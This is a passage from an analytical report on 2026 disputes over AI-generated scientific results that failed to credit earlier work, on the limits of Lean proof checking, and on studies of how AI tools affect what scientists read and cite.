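If the proof contains an odd step that an independent solver would choose only 1% of the time, the chance that it was copied rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a shared mistake or peculiar notation is stronger evidence of copying than a shared standard technique.

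Anyone can search a model's training data for the earlier paper if the data is public, but for most of the leading models only the company can. Finding the paper there does not prove that the model used it, because a model may learn almost nothing from a document that appears once. The cleanest test would be to retrain the model without the paper, but for a large model that would be prohibitively expensive.

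Language models are good at rephrasing, so different wording is poor evidence that a model worked independently. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents. Earlier studies had instead asked experts how novel such ideas were.

The experts judged that 24% of the documents either matched an earlier paper's method point by point or borrowed a large part of it without credit. That figure includes only cases that the earlier papers' authors confirmed, and adding the unconfirmed cases raises it to 36%. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching such borrowed ideas.

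These results are a good reason to check a model's claim that an idea is new. But experts who have been told to look for borrowing may see it too readily, as may authors looking for their own ideas in someone else's text. People also propose ideas that others have already published, so the whole 24% can't be attributed to the use of AI.

Borrowing can also be partial, since a theorem can be new even if its method is not. Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to several Erdős problems, stresses that the solutions closely follow earlier human arguments. Three of them, including the solution to #728, appear to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Several of the disputes of 2026 were about credit for methods.

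### Disputes over published work

In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its Astra model. The paper originally described the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians soon complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

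A result in an OpenAI paper lowered the known limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. An early step applies the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function, to the functions that mathematicians use to prove such limits. The paper presented this step as new. Miller (2026) pointed out in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that the step had already appeared in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, which OpenAI did not cite.

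Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, was "deeply impressed" by the main result. He said the citation may be missing because OpenAI was careless, or because its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer identify its sources. He told Scientific American that the problem seemed "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct. His own example can't support that claim, because he stopped reading on the second page. The model could also have arrived at the use of such a standard tool independently.

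Whatever the model did, somebody should have found the 2016 paper before publication. Miller reports that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned it first. An hour later, the first result was OpenAI's new paper. This is a small but direct example of AI-generated work making its predecessor harder to find.

The other complaint concerned groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not sofic, and the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper. He mainly blamed the company's "big PR machine" for an announcement that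 made it sound as if people had been stuck.

OpenAI changed the wording of the announcement and told Scientific American that it would make small updates to the paper. It maintained that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. But by 16 August, Miller had received no reply. The announcement's passage on attribution discussed crediting a proof to an AI system instead of a person, but not how to credit the earlier researchers whose ideas the system had used.

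Even a specialist may be unable to tell where an AI-generated argument comes from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, which discusses another of the ten results, Yuen says he spent about an hour asking ChatGPT about the context of a key calculation. He still had little idea of that context afterward, so he invited experts who found the calculation familiar to contact him. He wasn't accusing OpenAI of copying, but if the calculation has a forgotten source, neither the proof nor ChatGPT led him to it.

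Credit came up again with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross reviewed and accepted the proof. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) state that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". They don't name that work, which was presumably published, or suggest how the omission happened. Their remark carries some weight because they had just confirmed the result and weren't asking for credit themselves.

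A dispute in November was more clearly a failed search. Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, had AI agents examine NASA lidar data, laser scans that can map the ground beneath a forest. He announced that they had found a Maya site in Mexico that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody had reported. The Mexican government's database had no record of it. The archaeologist Sarah Parcak then pointed out that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published it (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site*). His team's 2025 paper analysed scans covering 95,000 square kilometres.

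Miotti accepted the correction and explained that the agents had missed the site when searching the literature. This seems plausible, because a paper on such a large area might well not mention a particular site in its title or abstract. The agents also appear to have found the site by examining the scans, so there is little reason to suspect they had memorised it. The error came to light because the announcement spread widely enough to reach someone who knew the earlier work, so a less exciting rediscovery might have gone uncorrected.

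### Disputes over unpublished work

A literature search cannot find unpublished earlier work, so checking if an AI reproduced it means finding out whether private information reached the model or the people running it.

In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed towards infinity in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that on 15 August they had obtained a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

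They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. They told him that the model did not look up user data but did not answer his question about training, Smithsonian magazine reports. He has stressed that he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and that he is not accusing anyone.

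OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public. It concedes that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of OpenAI's products might have helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also argues that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result includes an outside force, while OpenAI's does not, and the company recognises their priority for the version with a force.

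The differences are decent evidence against direct copying but weaker evidence against a hint, because knowing which approach works can save a lot of effort without leaving a trace in the final proof. OpenAI did have one hint. It says it began the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumours were connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge.

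Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that both efforts relied on an outside force, an approach Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed in published work. When two AI-assisted teams compete, the mathematicians who developed the approach can easily get less attention than either team.

A dispute over earlier work also arose in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing technique. The enzymes were already known. Anthropic's claimed discovery was a repeating pattern in the DNA around them, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026).

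MIT Technology Review Japan also reports that critics pointed to earlier research and accused the company of exaggeration. In a widely shared post, one biologist argued that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

Even if other researchers had noticed the pattern first, that alone would not prove copying, because two groups searching the same kind of data can easily find the same thing. Outsiders can't settle the question without the company's training records and the full search logs.

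Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the core question in the Navier–Stokes dispute as whether researchers can safely use the leading AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Researchers who decide they can't may keep their most interesting work away from AI assistants, including the parts where a literature search would have helped most.

### Why a proof checker can't find earlier work

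Many of the new AI proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, but not whether someone has already published the proof. A Lean version of Alon's proof would pass even if it were credited to GPT-5.

OpenAI's ten August results illustrate this well. Each came with a Lean proof, but that did nothing to reveal Miller's missing citation.

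Code can pass a formal check without proving a paper's main theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim, and then search the literature separately for earlier work.

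In principle, a large library of formal proofs could help with that search, because a program could look for a theorem with the same content. But Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny proportion of published mathematics has been formalized in Lean. The program would also need a good definition of "the same theorem". Logical equivalence won't work, because every proved theorem already follows from the axioms, which makes any two of them equivalent.

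### Checks that can find it

The easiest check is to open a new conversation and ask who has already studied the problem, without mentioning the new proof. This eventually produced the reference to Alon's paper, but the researchers tried it only after they knew the paper existed, and one success is weak evidence of how often the check works.

A second search should look for the method. Searching only for the new limit on packing balls would have found nothing, because the limit was new, but searching for the tools used in the proof would have led to Miller's paper. The same applies outside mathematics. The Maya agents could have searched for earlier surveys that used the same NASA scans, as well as for reports of the site.

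Specialists can catch what these searches miss. Feng and colleagues' count of new Erdős solutions fell again after they circulated the answers privately among outside experts. They describe even their final classification as an upper bound on novelty, a sensible way to report any AI-generated result. A paper could also list its authors' failed searches, as mathematicians already do on the Erdős website.

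Specialists need time to check whether AI-produced results credit earlier work. The Yang–Mills committee argues for holding such results for a short, fixed period so that an account of what they establish can appear alongside them. It also plans to recruit experts to review whether the attribution is fair. But this would be difficult at the rate AI systems now produce results. If checking one paper's sources took a specialist one day, the 722 papers OpenAI released in October would take one person almost three working years.

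People disagree somewhat about who should do the checking. In a commentary described in Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), scientists at Northwestern and the US National Institutes of Health place the responsibility on scientists who use AI. Feng and colleagues likewise believe people should write mathematics papers even when the AI's text is correct, because only people can be accountable for attributions.

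That seems right for the final paper, but a scientist using a commercial model can't inspect its training data. Before announcing a result, the company that trained the model could search that data for close matches to the main steps of the argument, much as a journal checks a manuscript for copied text. The search would need to match ideas as well as wording, and it would miss sources that were never in the data. But it would be the most direct way to look for subconscious plagiarism, and it might have found Miller's paper.

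## Has AI narrowed or widened what scientists read and cite?

Tests can show which papers AI tools return, but scientists still decide what to read and cite. If the tools are changing those decisions, the change should eventually appear in reference lists. Researchers who used reference lists to study the move from printed to online journals reached opposite conclusions.

### The earlier dispute over online search

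Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, combined a database of 34 million articles and their citations with records of when journals went online. As more issues became available online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer journals and articles. Evans suggested that online search and hyperlinks quickly lead researchers to the prevailing opinion, while browsing printed volumes had made them more likely to come across older work.

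Six years later, a team at Google found the opposite trend in the age of citations. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014) reported that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. Articles at least 20 years old received 13%. About two-thirds of the rise came after 2001, when publishers were digitising back issues and search engines were starting to rank results by relevance instead of listing the newest first. Google had an interest in this conclusion because it runs Google Scholar, but *Reviving the past* (Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues, 2015) found very similar results using a different data source.

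Both findings could be true. Evans related citations to how much of the literature was online, while the Google team tracked the total over time. Old articles could be cited more overall for other reasons, even if online access made citing them less likely. Evans's data also end in 2005, when relevance ranking was still fairly new.

Citations to old articles may have risen partly because the growth rate of the literature changed. If output grows by the same percentage every year, the share of all articles that are at least ten years old stays constant. That share falls when growth speeds up and rises when it slows, so a slowdown would favour old work without any help from search engines. Verstak and colleagues argue that the rapid growth in publishing should have favoured recent articles, which would make the rise of old ones more impressive, but this holds only if growth was speeding up.

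Citations can also become older and more concentrated at the same time, for example if everyone starts citing the same few classics from the 1970s. The Google team didn't measure concentration, so its figures don't show that neglected old papers benefited.

### What users of language models read and cite

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied the effect of language models using 2.1 million preprints from three online archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024 (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, December 2025). To detect model use, they compared the words in abstracts written before 2023 with the words GPT-3.5 used when it rewrote those abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the month when one of the author's abstracts first looked machine-assisted. They then compared adopters' references before and after that month with those of similar authors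 who had not adopted.

They also had records of 246 million visits to papers on arXiv, the largest of the archives, showing whether each reader came from Bing or Google. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, so the researchers could compare the change among Bing users with the change among Google users.

| | Reading: Bing users after the chatbot, compared with Google users | Citing: adopters, compared with non-adopters |
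|---|---|---|
| Books | 26.3% more visits | 11.9% more likely to cite |
| Median age of works | 0.18 years younger | 0.379 years younger |
| Existing citations | Fewer | 2.34% lower citation impact |

These results count against the fear that AI would send everyone to the same famous papers. The reading data are especially useful because they measure what people opened rather than what they cited. But the data include visits from people who used Bing's ordinary search, and the chatbot may have attracted new users with different interests.

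The changes in the age and fame of cited work were small. Adopters' references were about four and a half months newer. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, which could explain some of the drop in citation impact. A shift towards recent work also does little to resurface a finding forgotten in 1960. The increase in citations to books is more promising, since searching long texts can turn up results buried in them, but the increase was not statistically significant in one of the three archives.

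The team counted only citations it could confirm as real, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), so invented references, which tend to have recent dates, don't explain the younger reference lists. Adopters don't seem to be copying what models suggest from memory either, because models choosing references on their own cite older work than human authors do, as Liu and colleagues found. They may have been using live search, or using the model mainly to write.

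### AI as a research method

A second large study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), looked at scientists who use AI to do research, for example by training a neural network to predict the shapes of proteins. It is often cited as evidence that AI narrows science, but it did not test how AI assistants affect what scientists read and cite. The paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, and Evans is one of its authors. Principal component analysis, which comes from Karl Pearson's 1901 sleeping beauty, is among the most common methods it counts as AI, so a biologist can be counted as using AI without ever having asked an AI assistant for a reference.

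The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957 among 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers then turned papers into embeddings, drew random batches, and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, which suggests questions with few or scattered records may get less attention.

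Citations were also spread less evenly among AI papers than among other papers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 when one paper has nearly all of them, was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers, which made up only 0.75% of the total, with other papers. This comparison can't establish their claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". That would be true only if AI had drawn researchers away from topics they would otherwise have studied.

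Some papers cite the same earlier work but not each other. The most similar of these pairs were much more alike than the most similar pairs in which one paper cited the other, so some researchers may be repeating work they don't know about. However, the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them, and the closest match in a larger group will usually be closer by chance.

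### Reference lists since deep research agents

Kusumegi's data end before deep research agents arrived, and AI use has spread quickly since. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August. Studies that isolate the references chosen with deep research agents are hard to find, but several studies of broader AI use cover 2025.

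The broadest study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It estimated the range of topics by measuring how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers differed. This difference hardly changed in physics and mathematics, while in computer science it had been falling since 2015, well before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but much of this came from standard passages on matters such as licences and authors' roles. When the researchers removed 105 common phrases, the drop in vocabulary difference was much smaller.

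This is decent evidence against a large, sudden narrowing. The measure could easily miss a small one, because two random papers have so little in common that its value is always near the maximum.

Reference lists also kept getting longer. The growth sped up in the health and life sciences but levelled off in computer science and physics. Bekkerman and colleagues think biomedical researchers may have begun using language models for literature reviews, but they had no data on how researchers found the papers they cited. The levelling off in computer science, where language models have affected writing most, also counts slightly against this explanation.

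In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, a study of 69,209 health informatics papers, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that papers written with AI help had longer reference lists covering a wider range of topics, although the papers themselves covered fewer topics. They point out that a broader list isn't necessarily better, because some of the extra references may have little to do with the argument.

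*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) found that papers with more signs of AI writing cited a broader range of fields, but that this link weakened substantially as language models spread. If the models were causing the breadth, one would expect the link to hold or strengthen.

Some evidence also suggests that AI directs citations towards famous researchers. Zhao and colleagues, several of whom worked on the *Science* study, examined the real references in papers that also contained invented ones. The real references were generally to more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers. This result may differ from the *Science* study's because authors who leave invented references in a paper have probably accepted a model's suggestions without much checking, while the adopters in the *Science* study include careful users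 and people who only wanted help with their English.

Papers increasingly repeat recent work without citing it. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared about 26,000 papers in eight fields with a fixed number of papers from the previous five years. They looked for passages with very similar meanings, leaving out pairs that shared an author or an exact run of five words. The share of text with a match averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. Matched pairs of papers rose from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but pairs in which one paper cited the other rose only from 27 to 36.

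Some of these pairs may involve earlier findings that the later authors should have known about. In 2025, a language model judged 139 of the matches to express essentially the same scientific idea. Many others could be routine background that needs no citation. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause. The rise is also consistent with the flat trend in topics, because a change in about 1% of the text would barely alter the difference between whole papers.

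### Why the cause is hard to establish

Researchers who use AI differ from those who don't, and they also study different topics. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) reports that economics working papers that disclosed AI use had references with a median age 1.24 years younger than other papers. But 19.3% of the papers disclosing AI use mentioned AI in the title or abstract, compared with 2.5% of the others, and research about AI naturally cites recent work. When papers that mentioned AI were excluded, the gap fell to 0.54 years (standard error 0.32, 95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 1.2), so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

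Kusumegi's team reduced this problem by following the same authors over time, and left core AI fields out of its main analysis. But an author might start using a language model and move to a newer subject in the same year. The 0.379-year change is smaller than the economics gap that remained after removing papers about AI, so a modest shift in topics could account for it.

The way the team dated adoption has also led to a dispute. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that someone who posts more papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged. If each paper has a 10% chance of being flagged, an author who posts one has a 10% chance of becoming an "adopter" that month, while an author who posts five has a chance of

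1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

By definition, the month before adoption contains no flagged papers, so it tends to have fewer papers overall. Output will therefore seem to rise after adoption even if AI has no effect. When the critics replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", the apparent increase was as large as with their version of the real detector.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied by flagging papers at random at the same rate as their detector. The detector still gave a larger increase in output than random flagging did, as did several other methods that avoid the problem. They also argue that the criticism applies only to their estimate of output. That seems mostly right, because posting more papers in a month doesn't automatically make their references more recent. But the citation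 results, which neither side tested in this exchange, use the same adoption dates.

AI-writing detectors are also a poor guide to how someone searches. An author may polish an abstract with AI after finding every reference by hand, or use a deep research agent and write every sentence unaided. If only half the adopters used AI to find papers, and only they changed what they cited, the average change among adopters would be half the effect on those who searched with AI. Detectors go out of date too. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", once a well-known sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025.

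Authors' disclosures of AI use can also be incomplete. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a conference paper whose authors disclosed using AI only for grammar, but whose reference list included a link with a tag that ChatGPT adds. A Google Scholar search found nearly 17,000 articles with such links. These tags are fairly direct evidence that an author found a source through ChatGPT, but they disappear if the author tidies the link.

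Finally, a citation doesn't mean that anyone read the paper. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. If authors, reviewers and editors miss references to papers that don't exist, some of the real papers that AI suggests probably also go unread. A neglected paper could therefore gain citations while its finding remains practically unknown.

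### Could the effect feed on itself?

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes a "homogenization feedback loop" as the most consequential risk of using AI in science. In this loop, an assistant recommends well-known papers and scientists cite them. The new citations make those papers more prominent in search rankings and in the text that trains the next model, so the next assistant recommends them even more.

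A small calculation shows how this could build up. Suppose famous papers receive 30% of citations, and in each round human authors cite them at the previous round's overall rate. An assistant chooses one citation in five, and its odds of picking a famous paper are twice a human author's. The famous papers' share rises to 33% after one round and 47% after five. If the assistant's odds were instead 10% lower than a human author's, the share would fall to 28% after five rounds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI could either raise or lower the famous papers' share, depending on whether the citations people take from it are more or less concentrated on those papers than the ones they would have chosen themselves.

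The evidence for each step varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Assistants favour certain papers | Measured in tests |
| Scientists cite what assistants suggest | Measured only indirectly, with conflicting results on whether famous work gains |
| New citations raise a paper in later searches | Some tools rank partly by citations, but the effect on later citing is unmeasured |
| New papers train models to favour the same work more strongly | Unmeasured |

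The first step of the loop is well supported. Alemohammad and colleagues found that models from different companies prefer the same papers and keep selecting among them in repeated rounds. The evidence on the second step is mixed. The *Science* study found a small shift towards less-cited work, which would weaken the loop, but the evidence from papers with invented references suggests the opposite.

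Deep research agents may affect the second step more, because they give the user a finished review with its references already chosen. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) argue in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* that people who read these reviews become more likely to cite the papers in them, but they did not track what users went on to cite. They asked Ai2's Asta the same ten questions twice, four days apart, and the references changed notably. This instability makes searches harder to repeat, but it could spread attention among more papers.

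Asta's own records also suggest fairly wide coverage. Across 113,000 queries, it cited some 2 million publications about 4 million times, an average of two citations per publication. A small group of papers could still be cited far more often than average, and 2 million is a small part of the literature.

Part of a feedback loop is already visible for invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of non-existent works because other papers have cited them. An author or AI tool that checks a reference there may take the listing as proof that the work exists and cite it again. The researchers also warn that future models will learn these references from the papers that contain them, but they did not test this.
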